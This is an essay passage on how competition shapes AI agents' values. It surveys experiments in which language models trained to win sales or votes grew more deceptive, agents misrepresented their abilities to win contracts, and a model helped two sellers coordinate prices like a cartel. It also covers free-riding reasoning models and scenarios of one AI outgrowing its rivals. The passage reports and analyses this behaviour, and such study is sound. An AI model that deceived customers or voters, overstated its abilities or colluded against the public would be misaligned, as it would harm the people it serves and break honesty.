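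The measures are also crude. GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number that wasn't in the source, which would include true figures and miss lies without numbers. It counted a statement as populist if it used phrases like "fight for the people", which many honest candidates use.

A more basic problem with calling this a bargain is that the models seem to have gained little from the deception. The share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, together they would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points Llama gained. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of subtler exaggeration, nearly all the gain came from pitches that were more persuasive without being deceptive. A company could then have discarded the deceptive pitches and kept almost all of the extra sales, though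 the worry is that it would have no particular reason to check for them.

### What the simulated customers couldn't do

The gain in sales did carry over to people. The 38 paid participants in a test preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, but nobody bought anything. A simulated customer can't open the parcel, find that the case isn't silicone and leave a bad review, and simulated voters don't hear from journalists. The simulated audience had no equivalent to the information about quality that patients had when competition improved care in the English hospitals. El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabrication, but they also argue that simulated customers will become more realistic as people let AI assistants do their shopping, since the audience for a pitch will then be a language model.

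One of El and Zou's comparisons comes close to a multipolar trap, though their main result concerns how a single model behaves under an incentive. They had two versions of Llama, one from each training method, compete in sales, and the two nearly tied, 50.5 to 49.5. Both misrepresented products slightly more often than the untrained model. If two rival sellers had trained them, each would be back to about half the sales, with a little more deception than before. Both sellers would be worse off if they cared about honesty or feared a fine.

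El and Zou kept the winning messages and trained the same model on them. No model ever replaced another, so the study didn't test selection among AIs. Evolutionary forces may still apply to AI agents "in exactly the same way" as to people, as the linguist Mark Liberman wrote in *"Moloch's bargain"?* on Language Log.

When researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

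Models can also become deceptive without further training. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and rewrote their own instructions. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Here again, existing agents changed their behaviour in response to an incentive, and none died out.

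### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether a group of agents would ruin a resource they all needed. In one version, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if fewer than five tons are left. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, they can keep fishing indefinitely. Two other versions apply the same mathematics to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

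Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each one five times in each of three versions of the simulation. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the shared resource for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other models never did, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

This resembles the thousand fish farms, but the incentives are different. Suppose four agents catch 10 tons every month. If the fifth takes the other 60 in the first month, it ends up with 60 tons, but if it takes 10 a month, it ends up with 120. Each extra ton it catches now leaves two fewer to catch next month, so even a completely selfish agent should hold back until the last month. It has a reason to empty the lake at once only if it expects the others to do so. The game is therefore closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's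 dilemma, and agents that empty the lake and get 20 tons each have either made a mistake or failed to trust one another.

Other results from GovSim suggest that mistakes caused much of the overuse. Models that were better at working out how much the group could safely take also lasted longer. When an agent had to choose alone, even the best model made the sustainable choice only 30 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount kept the resource going about four months longer on average. Talking also helped, since agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 per cent.

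A selfish agent also did some damage. When Piatti and colleagues gave a group of four GPT-4o agents a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not tested, lasted all 12 months in every run and caught 99.5 per cent of the possible total. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month of every run, but got a perfect score with the extra sentence.

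The researchers also tried a version about housemates who have to take out the rubbish, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishing version. Eight models that had destroyed the fishery also played this version, and five of them kept the house habitable for the full year in every run. If the payoffs are the same, they can't explain the difference, so some of the models' apparent greed was a response to the fishing story.

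Mixed groups were more fragile. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents could cope with one GPT-4o-mini, which caught too much at first but cut back after the others talked to it. With two GPT-4o-minis, only one run in three lasted the year. With three, the agents emptied the lake within a month, because they fish once before they first talk. This is a problem for any agreement among AIs from different companies, since a careful developer can't choose its competitors.

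It helps to know what a sensible selfish agent would do before calling a collapse a trap. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) makes this comparison for groups that share an energy supply. It calculates whether sustainable use is possible and how much self-interested agents would use, depending on how much they care about the future. It describes the overuse as self-defeating and a failure of coordination, which is also the best description of most of the GovSim collapses.

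Better reasoning should prevent collapses that come from mistakes, but it could make a true dilemma worse. In a public goods game, players can pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. Paying helps the group but leaves the payer with less money, so an agent that works this out has a reason not to contribute. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in such games. If this holds generally, more capable AIs will be better at avoiding disasters caused by mistakes, but also better at noticing when restraint puts them at a disadvantage.

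Agents that escape a trap may do so at someone else's expense. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a study by Tian (2026) in which a language model wrote strategic advice for two sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. The sellers benefit from this cooperation, but for everyone else it amounts to a cartel.

### Strategies passed to successors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) adds successive generations of agents, which GovSim did not have. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, one agent can give some of its units to the other, which receives double the amount. The same two agents never meet twice, but the donor can see how generous the recipient was last time. After the last round, the richer half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join them.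 This repeats for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times for each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became much richer through cooperation in three runs. In those runs, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent on average. In the other two, it gave away 44 and 47 per cent, so a small difference at the start may have decided the result. GPT-4o's populations became slightly poorer in all five runs. Several of Gemini 1.5 Flash's populations improved for a while and then crashed.

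In another version of the experiment, donors could pay to destroy some of a recipient's wealth. Populations of Claude agents did better with this option, though they used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Populations of Gemini agents used it in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer.

Selection affected the agents' strategies, because richer agents stayed and passed theirs on. But much of the change may have come from the other part of Price's equation, imperfect copying. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that this copying bias explains the trend. The agents also knew that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

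Fixing the strategies before selection starts can reduce this problem. Willis and colleagues had language models write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, turned the strategies into programs, and let the successful programs replace the others. Cooperative strategies earned more than aggressive ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends the method to newer models and considers whether better reasoning will reduce that advantage by making aggressive strategies more effective.

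*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests language-model agents in a different game, the collective-risk dilemma, where a group must contribute enough to reach a shared target. If the group falls short, everyone risks losing whatever they kept.

If the richest players in such a game replaced the others, the result could depend on the number of groups. Members of a group reach their target or fail together, so the member who pays least never ends up poorer than the rest of the group. With several groups, however, a group whose members pay little may lose everything while a more generous group reaches its target. Similarly, William Muir's hens laid more eggs after he selected whole cages for breeding.

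### A market for wrong answers

The clearest evidence of selection comes from Pilgrim and colleagues' own experiment, published in October 2026. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

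In one market, agents paid 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for each token, a small piece of text, that they wrote. At the start, the average agent used about 310 tokens and got 37 per cent of its answers right, so it was losing more than 200 units a round in either market and would be bankrupt by the fifth round.

In a third group, which had no market, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of random survivors, to see what effect rewording had without selection. They ran each version ten times.

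| | Right answers, first round | Last round | Tokens used, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The second market selected against agents that used more tokens. Because agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes, this also selected against accuracy, even though the market did not penalise correct answers. By the end, the prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from the same founder.

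The group without selection addresses the problem that Vallinder and Hughes left open. Rewording alone seemed to make agents more accurate, though with ten runs this could be chance, so some of the improvement in the first market may have come from rewording. In the second market, selection produced a fall to 10 per cent even though rewording, if anything, made agents more accurate. The agents couldn't have planned this, since they had no memory and nobody told them about the payments or whether their answers were right.

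The result depends on customers paying for answers without checking them. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that bad agents are less likely to succeed when someone verifies the work. They haven't yet tested a market that charges for both tokens and errors, as most real ones do to some extent. This also wasn't a multipolar trap, because the agents didn't affect each other's earnings and it was the customers who lost out.

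### How far this supports the argument

Pilgrim and colleagues' second market illustrates, on a small scale, two premises in the argument against natural progress. Accuracy reduced an agent's fitness, and the accurate agents lost out. The market also shows that a harmful trait can spread among AIs even if no AI or person wants it to.

The experiment doesn't show that what competition removes is lost permanently. Rewording alone may improve accuracy, so the models that calculated silently might well have recovered if the researchers had started penalizing errors halfway through. The researchers didn't test this, though it would be easy to do.

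In all these studies, people set the payoffs and decided how copying worked. That makes the studies closer to breeding than to an ecosystem that nobody controls, so they can't settle the argument between Boudry and Hendrycks about whether AIs would start to evolve on their own. The changes in the experiments with successors were also superficial, because they were made in the prompt. An owner can easily delete "Silence is mandatory" from a prompt, but a habit trained into the model is much harder to find and remove.

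The biggest gap in these experiments is that none gave the agents anything they could enjoy for its own sake, so they could not show whether competition would remove it. The argument is most worrying for things like leisure or consciousness, which might have no customers in an economy run by AIs. Customers who want accuracy or honesty can pay for them once they can check for them, and competition then works in the customers' favour, as it did in the market that fined errors.

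## Whether competition produces cooperation and value again

Love and curiosity evolved without any market demand for them, in animals that were competing for food and mates, often with little to spare. If harsh competition produced them once, it might produce something similar among AIs, even after earlier competition had removed it. This possibility seriously challenges the premise that competition doesn't bring lost values back.

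AI researcher Beren Millidge develops this idea in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave in San Diego on 3 December 2025. He contrasts two futures. In "AI monotheism", one system improves itself until it has all the power, so everything depends on whether its values are good. In "AI polytheism", many AIs, perhaps trillions, compete. Alexander expected such competition to strip AIs of every value except gaining resources. Millidge asks whether anything similar happens among living things that already compete this intensely.

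### Why plankton aren't all the same

Millidge gives plankton that live on sunlight as one example. A cell that wastes energy leaves fewer descendants than its neighbours, and he describes the ocean as mostly uniform. There are thousands of species, even though one might expect a single best plankton to have displaced all the others. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton in 1961.

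Millidge gives several reasons for the variety. No organism can be good at everything, because energy spent on growth isn't available for defence. Each species also creates openings for others, such as those that eat it. His main technical idea is frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. When one kind of plankton becomes common, the viruses and predators that specialise in it multiply until it loses its advantage. Millidge compares this to people forming a coalition against whoever is winning.

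Suppose two kinds, A and B, grow at the rates

$$w_A=1.11-0.05x,\qquad w_B=1.10-0.05(1-x)$$

where $x$ is A's share of the population. With no penalty for being common, A would eventually take over. With the penalty, both grow at 1.08 when A has 60 per cent, and the shares stay there. B survives because the penalty for being common, 0.05, is larger than its built-in disadvantage of 0.01.

The musicians who survived because their rivals lived off them were another case of this. Frequency dependence protects variety, but it protects a value only if those who hold it also differ from their rivals in some way that matters to predators or customers. If musicians and their rivals eat the same food and catch the same viruses, the musicians lose as before. Their rivals could also split into ten specialised kinds, none of which plays music.

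Ocean life provides evidence for Bostrom's fears as well as for Millidge's hopes. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth, has only roughly 2,000 genes. It has lost the gene for an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, which is poisonous to it, and depends on nearby microbes to remove the chemical. It is a little like an upload that outsources its arithmetic. So an ecosystem can be diverse even though some of its most successful members have lost the functions that other organisms could perform for them.

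Millidge doesn't suggest that plankton have values. His argument for the return of value depends on social animals.

### Where kindness comes from

Millidge thinks human values can be traced to competition, whereas people who worry about AI often treat them as an arbitrary list that somebody would have to specify item by item. Animals with friends get help when they are in trouble. Play and curiosity lead an animal to try things that might work better than what it already does. Anger makes people punish cheats even when it would be easier to let them go. He even defends envy, arguing that it limits differences in power and that someone much stronger than everyone else has little reason to cooperate.

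Culture then turns these drives into ideas such as duty and justice, which societies teach because societies that hold them work together better. Millidge's example is liberalism, which lets people with different beliefs trade instead of fighting. He notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. (They did some of this with gunboats, so the example also shows that a society can be cooperative at home and brutal abroad.)

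Millidge also disagrees with Alexander's view that slack protects values. He argues that competition produced those values and that slack at best leaves them unchanged. In his view, traits drift when selection relaxes, and most drift leads to strange results that nobody wants.

Biologists have worked out when helping others can spread by selection. Suppose helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the recipient $b$. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if $rb>c$, where $r$ is how closely they are related, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. Robert Trivers described direct reciprocity in 1971, in which animals help those who will help them in return. In indirect reciprocity, an animal helps those who have a reputation for helping others. Martin Nowak put the three conditions side by side in 2006:

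$$r>\frac{c}{b},\qquad m>\frac{c}{b},\qquad q>\frac{c}{b}$$

Here $m$ is the chance that two partners will meet again, and $q$ is the chance that one knows the other's reputation. The middle condition is another form of the threshold for repeated games. If helping takes 1 unit from the giver and gives 3 to the recipient, siblings will help each other but cousins won't. Unrelated partners will help if their chance of meeting again is more than one in three.

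The formulas don't include feelings. Bacteria can help their relatives, presumably without feeling affection. Mammals cooperate partly because they evolved to be fond of each other, and the argument depends on whether selection would produce that fondness again.

Millidge points to pets, which plainly show affection and curiosity. But dogs and people inherited much of their emotional capacity from the same early mammals, and people then bred dogs for affection, so the two species are closer to one example of these traits evolving than to two. Octopuses are a better test, because our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago. In the 1990s, Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave eight octopuses a floating bottle, and two of them repeatedly blew it around the tank with jets of water, apparently in play. However, most octopuses live alone, and many will eat each other.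 Curiosity may therefore evolve again more easily than friendship.

A commenter on Millidge's talk argued that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Competition explains why both animals have legs for walking, but someone who had seen only mice would not have predicted the crab's. Competition can also produce our worst traits again. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent aliens would plausibly share our selfishness and desire for dominance, because altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions.

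### Six conditions, applied to AIs

Millidge lists six such conditions himself and asks whether AIs would meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What AIs might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One AI could pull far ahead of the others |
| Dealings that benefit both sides | There is something to gain by cooperating | AIs with one goal each may have little to trade |
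| Cheating that others can deter | Much of morality exists to deter it | AIs that read each other's states might make it impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats pay for it later | AIs could remember every encounter and never die |
| Communication | Partners can make agreements | AIs could exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computation | Simple rules cost less than working out each case | AIs might have enough computing power to do without rules |

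Better memory and communication should make cooperation easier. Millidge thinks AIs could cooperate far more than people do, since people forget old wrongs and have to compress their thoughts into words.

Equal power is more doubtful, because an AI with more chips can run more copies of itself and use them to get more chips. Millidge replies that being more powerful than any one rival is very different from being more powerful than all of them together. Suppose one AI has 20 per cent of the world's computing power and eight others have 10 per cent each. Any three of the others could together outmatch it. But if it doubled its computing power every month while theirs stayed the same, it would equal all eight together after two months, so they would have to notice, agree and act before then.

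Copying also affects kinship. Two identical copies have a relatedness $r$ of 1, so in theory one should help the other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses, even if they have no reputations to protect and will never meet again. An AI's own copies would then be its most reliable partners, and it would need others less. But two copies of one model can work for rival companies, and if they take their goals from their instructions, they will compete.

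AIs might also merge. Millidge doubts that an AI with other values would join a larger mind that wants only paper clips. A commenter replied that the two could form a mind whose values reflect their bargaining power, such as one that cares 99 per cent about paper clips and 1 per cent about staples, and that both might be better off.

The result depends on what "cares 1 per cent" means. Let $P$ and $S$ be the shares of resources that go to paper clips and staples. If the merged mind maximises

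$$0.99P+0.01S$$

it should make nothing but paper clips, because each unit of resources counts for 99 times as much there. If it maximises $0.99\ln P+0.01\ln S$, so that the first few staples matter much more than later ones, it gives staples 1 per cent of everything. A weak party would therefore need to bargain for a guaranteed share, and it would need some power at the time of the deal to get one.

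The ability to read one another's states is probably the biggest difference between AIs and people. Two programs that can inspect each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once. In the simplest case, each program cooperates if the other is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Nobody can gain by changing one copy, because the other would then defect. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and several colleagues, including Yudkowsky, showed that the programs don't have to be identical for this to work. Each can search for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperate if it finds one.

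If such methods worked for real AIs, many traps would disappear. The fish farmers could have kept their pact if each had been able to check what the others would do. But an AI company has good reasons to keep its model's inner workings secret from rivals, and the program an AI shows to others may not be the one it runs. Researchers also still find it difficult to predict a model's behavior from its internal states.

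If perfect monitoring made cheating impossible, nobody would need honour, suspicion or forgiveness. Millidge accepts that much of what people call human values would then fade, but adds that this might be good.

### Rules that agents can do without

The last condition may be the hardest for AIs to satisfy. Millidge regards moral rules as shortcuts. People who steal usually suffer for it in the end, and the rule "don't steal" means people don't have to work this out every time. An AI that could calculate exactly when stealing would benefit it would not need the shortcut. Such AIs might still cooperate most of the time, or even always, but they would do so because they had calculated that it benefited them, not because they valued cooperation.

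One commenter objected that dropping a habit of cooperation takes no extraordinary intelligence, because ordinary people drop habits as soon as they stop being useful. A child who learns to ask his parents for lifts stops asking when he can drive. Someone wearing high heels for the first time changes a decades-old way of walking. If cooperation is only a useful habit, an AI will drop it just as easily. The commenter thinks what matters is whether an agent cares about a friend for the friend's own sake. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will betray its partners once it stops benefiting, and it makes little difference whether it reasons this out each time or relies on habit for a while.

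One counterargument extends a point the economist Robert Frank made about people in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), that real scruples can earn more than calculation when others can see them. Suppose two partners can earn 10 each from a joint venture, but either could cheat and take 15. If people can recognise a cheat in advance, someone who always calculates will find no partner and earn nothing, while someone who would feel too guilty to cheat will earn 10. AIs that can read each other's states would be able to recognise cheats in advance far more often than people can.

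So the same ability that makes some human values unnecessary could favour real trustworthiness. But that trustworthiness wouldn't have to involve anything like guilt. Code that prevents an AI from breaking a particular contract would satisfy the other party just as well and leave the AI free to cheat everyone else.

### Bodies, hives and larger minds

Cooperation has sometimes gone so far that the partners became a single organism. Biologists call these events major evolutionary transitions. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) reviews the main examples. Genes joined into chromosomes, one microbe began living inside another to form the complex cell, single cells formed bodies, and some animals formed colonies like those of ants. In each case, units that had reproduced separately came to succeed or fail at reproducing together.

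Some transitions unite relatives. The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg, so most of them can give up reproducing and still pass on their genes through the eggs or sperm. When a transition unites unrelated organisms, their interests have to become aligned in some other way. For example, the mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria. They now mostly pass from mother to child, so they do well only if their hosts have children.

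Millidge thinks many AI minds might combine into what he calls a super-mind, as cells once combined into animals, because they could expand without risking betrayal. A pharaoh who wanted a larger empire had to send a general, who might try to take the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge hopes that a super-mind would have to offer values that many different minds could accept, since otherwise they would have no reason to join.

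Cooperation within a body can also fail. Cancer cells go back to reproducing for themselves, which harms the body, and Millidge expects something similar inside a super-mind. Rainey describes cancers that have become independent lineages, including one that spreads from dog to dog and has outlived the animal in which it began by thousands of years. Cooperation on this scale therefore needs constant policing, and a super-mind would have to keep its own parts working for the whole.

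A single mind would also be limited in size. A signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so a copy sent there could change a great deal between messages. Millidge expects parts of a mind that are far enough apart to develop different values. They would then be several large minds, which might compete with one another.

Alexander wrote a story with this pattern, *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), a year after his essay on Moloch. The Goddess of Cancer creates life and gives it a single command, "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER." Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, shows living things something better, but they answer that they can't disobey their maker. She tells them they don't need to disobey. Cells that join into bodies multiply faster than cells that stay in the swamp. Later, animals do better by forming packs, and tribes do better by forming civilisations.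 Each time, the Goddess of Cancer sets the parts of the new unit against each other and then sets one unit against another, and a larger kind of cooperation follows.

This is quite an accurate summary of major transitions, including the wars, but the ending is different. People rewrite their genomes, free themselves from "Darwinian bonds" and spread through the stars, and the Goddess of Cancer no longer has power over them. According to the story, "omnibenevolent angels" will rule. Competition has brought people to the point where they can stop competing, and something very like the Gardener from Alexander's earlier essay then takes over. The happy ending begins when competition stops, which weakens the story as a reason to trust competition.

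The parts of a new unit don't always benefit from joining it. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 of the thousands of genes their ancestors probably had. Rainey considers how people and AI could together become a new kind of individual. In one version, reproducing AI lineages form partnerships with people, as microbes do with their hosts. In another, AI passes from parents to children as part of how a child develops. He also describes an intermediate case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People would survive in all three cases, but in the third their position seems closer to that of mitochondria than to that of partners.

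### Cooperation without the weak

A reader of Millidge's talk asked him to consider what people have done to other animals. Humans are probably the most cooperative large animals that have ever lived, and they used this ability to build farms and slaughterhouses. Cooperation evolved among people of similar power and mostly left out those who had nothing to offer.

Reciprocity by itself gives an AI a reason to help people only if the favours it gets back are worth more to it than what it gives up. Suppose an AI can help a person by giving up computing time worth $3 to it, and the person can return a favour worth $2 to it. The AI loses a dollar on each exchange, so repeated dealings give it no reason to continue. Other AIs might shun one that cheats people, but only if they took the cheating as a sign of how it would treat them. They may not, just as few people refuse to do business with someone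 because he eats beef.

Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, so an economist could reply that the AI should offer a smaller favour. But the price may be too low for the weaker party to live on. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The horses were as strong as before, but a tractor did the same work for less than it cost to feed them.

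Another commenter suspected that Millidge's use of the phrase "human values" was misleading. A society of machines could have reputations, alliances and something that looks like affection without including people or any being that can enjoy it. Companies already have identities and make agreements, which is useful, but the commenter said that a world containing only companies "would be a dead one". The objection seems to be about experience. Competition does little to ensure that anyone has experiences, because a partner who wants reliable behaviour gets it whether or not anyone feels anything.

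### Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber

Even if AIs need curiosity or friendship for some purpose, they may have better ways to achieve it. A commenter compared parts of Millidge's talk to a mistake that Yudkowsky once accused the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber of making.

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposes that a curious mind rewards itself for learning to describe what it has seen in fewer bits. Someone who understands gravity, for instance, can describe a thousand falling apples with one short law and a few details. Such a mind is bored by a dark room, where there is nothing left to compress, and by random noise, which can't be compressed. It is interested in things it is just learning to compress, and Schmidhuber regards science, music and jokes as by-products of the search for them.

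Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Yudkowsky recounts their exchange there in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of a later talk he gave. By his account, Schmidhuber said that the only goal anybody needs to give an AI is progress in compression, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky stood up and said that the AI could achieve this goal much better by building a device that encrypts a long string of identical digits and then reveals the key.

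Suppose the device produces a million encrypted 1s, which look like noise, so the AI can't compress them. Then the device displays a 256-bit key, and the AI can replace the whole string with the key and a short program. This saves well over 900,000 bits, and the AI can do it again a second later. No scientist could make discoveries at that rate, so an AI that cared only about compression would have no reason to do science.

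Schmidhuber may have claimed less than this. The New Atlantis's 2009 report on his talk described a theory of how human minds work and didn't mention any proposal about what goal to give an AI. His paper also treats curiosity mainly as an aid to solving other problems. But Yudkowsky's point holds either way. People looking for the best means to an end tend to consider only the means they already like, as did the biologists who expected animals to limit their own breeding.

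AIs might cooperate without friendship, just as they might do science without curiosity. Friendship may have been the best way for apes to get reliable help, since apes can't copy themselves. A company with 100 employees has 4,950 pairs of people who might distrust each other, and it spends heavily on managers, contracts and staff parties to keep them cooperating. An AI that needs 100 workers can run 100 copies of itself. When it gains chips, it makes more copies, which then gain more chips, a cycle one commenter called "zombie dynamics". An AI that understands why curiosity is useful can also choose to explore when it is worthwhile, without being curious.

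Millidge has a partial defence, however, because selection keeps variants that do better than those around them, even when better ones are possible. This is why people still have bad backs. AIs trained on human writing start with a good understanding of human values, and if developers also get them to care about those values, selection might leave the values in place for a long time. That would depend on how much of a competitive disadvantage the values were and how widely the AIs searched for alternatives. An AI that can redesign itself can search more widely than any ape could.

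### What Millidge concedes

In the discussion after the talk, a commenter argued that no natural force reliably produces goodness, and that competition is no better at it than slack. Millidge mostly agreed, saying that competition "can produce goodness" and did so in human evolution, but not always or systematically. He still thinks cooperation may be a common result of competition, but accepts that such cooperation might leave people out and might not match the values we consider good.

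Conceding this means giving up natural progress as a general claim, but the strictest form of the third premise still has a problem. Competition produced cooperation many times in a world that began with none, so it could presumably do so again among AIs. It is much less clear that competition would bring back affection, and there is no good evidence that it would bring back consciousness if the winning designs had lost it.

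Even a complete recovery might come too late for people. Life existed for roughly three billion years before the first animals appeared. AIs could change far faster, but as one commenter remarked, the interesting cooperation in these worlds might begin only after humanity is dead.

Millidge says he has no good answers about what to do, but his preliminary suggestions don't rely on waiting. He wants developers to make as many AIs as possible care about people, even if the AIs disagree about the details, so that they would band together against any AI that tried to turn the world into paper clips. He also hopes that implants will let people communicate with AIs quickly enough to take part in their society. The first suggestion uses frequency-dependent selection and coalition politics to protect good values, but people have to give AIs those values before the competition starts.

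## Whether good values must lose, and what restraint would cost

Giving AIs good values before competition starts helps only if those AIs can then compete successfully. The argument against natural progress seems to rule this out, because one of its premises is that any competitor who makes a sacrifice for a value loses. But a competitor can sometimes delay the sacrifice. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to leave his money to an orphanage can run his shop exactly as a greedy rival would until he retires.

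### Compete first, enjoy later

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea to AI. Suppose people and AIs that share their values control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and AIs with other goals control 1 per cent. The first group can copy any plan the other AIs have for gaining influence, so it should still have about 99 per cent of the influence in the long run. It needs only flexible influence, meaning power it can use later for any purpose.

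The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

The assumption doesn't require people to work as well as machines. In the talk where he criticised Alexander's essay, Joe Carlsmith distinguished labour from the values that direct it. A parent can hire a guard much stronger than anyone in the family, and the guard's strength then serves the parent's love for the children. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, but that human values might still compete if capable AIs work for them. Developers may fail to give AIs the intended values, which would also be a handicap, but he sets that problem aside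 to ask whether good values would be a disadvantage even if developers had solved it.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, had already argued in 2012 that in space the disadvantage would be tiny. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Every probe has to carry a lot of software and navigational data, so an instruction to create happy lives at the end of the journey might add only a billionth to what it stores. Since data is a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman guessed that this might slow the probe by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and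 meteorites and exploding stars would matter far more.

A tiny disadvantage can still be decisive if it has long enough to work. If one civilisation is slower by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ and the two start a distance $d$ apart, the faster one eventually surrounds the slower one, which gets only a sphere about

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

across. (This treats space as static and lets probes fly past each other's territory.) With a starting distance of 10 light-years and a disadvantage of a trillionth, the sphere is 10 trillion light-years across. That is hundreds of times wider than the region anyone starting from here could ever reach, because the universe is expanding and carries distant galaxies away too fast. The race therefore ends long before the Locusts can surround anyone, with each side holding about half.

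The musicians lost out to slightly faster-growing rivals because they used some of their resources on music in every period. They would have kept up if they had saved all their music for the end. Robin Hanson accepted this in his reply to Shulman, but said that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it.

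### Hanson's race for the stars

Hanson had good reason to raise the question of self-control, because he had worked out in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) what competition would do to colonists who could freely choose how to spread.

In his model, probes called seeds land at "oases" such as stars. A colony grows there for a while, then sends out $N$ seeds. Most of them die on the way, and $A$ is the number a colony has to launch for one to survive the trip on average. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it. Let $x$ be the distance between a colony and its daughter colonies, and $T$ the time from one landing to the next. The colonists at the front are those whose strategy achieves

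$$\max\ \frac{x}{T}\qquad\text{such that}\qquad \frac{N}{A}\ge 1$$

Colonies at the front move as fast as they can without dying out. If they had more than one surviving daughter colony on average, some variant could give up a little of that growth to launch earlier and pull ahead. So at a stable front each colony has exactly one surviving daughter on average, however many seeds it launches.

Suppose oases are 10 light-years apart, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one seed in 1,000 survives. A colony's resources double every decade, and each seed uses up one unit of them.

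| Years before launch | Seeds the colony can afford | Surviving daughters | Distance covered in 1,200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 512 | 0.5 | Dies out |
| 100 | 1,024 | 1 | 100 light-years |
| 150 | 32,768 | 33 | 70 light-years |

The colonies that wait 100 years lead the race, and they spend nearly everything on seeds. If all colonies waited 150 years, each could use 3 per cent of its resources to replace itself and spend the rest on whatever it valued. But if only one colony waited that long, others would reach the next star first.

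Seeds that can survive more collisions are very valuable at the front. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip and the risk is the same at every point of the trip, doubling a seed's toughness raises its chance of survival to one in a million. A colony would put up to a million times as many resources into making such a seed.

The model allows for large quiet regions full of unused resources, although the paper's title suggests that the colonists use up everything. Colonists who fall behind care mostly about catching up and have little patience for slow projects, so some of the loss comes from resources that nobody stays to use.

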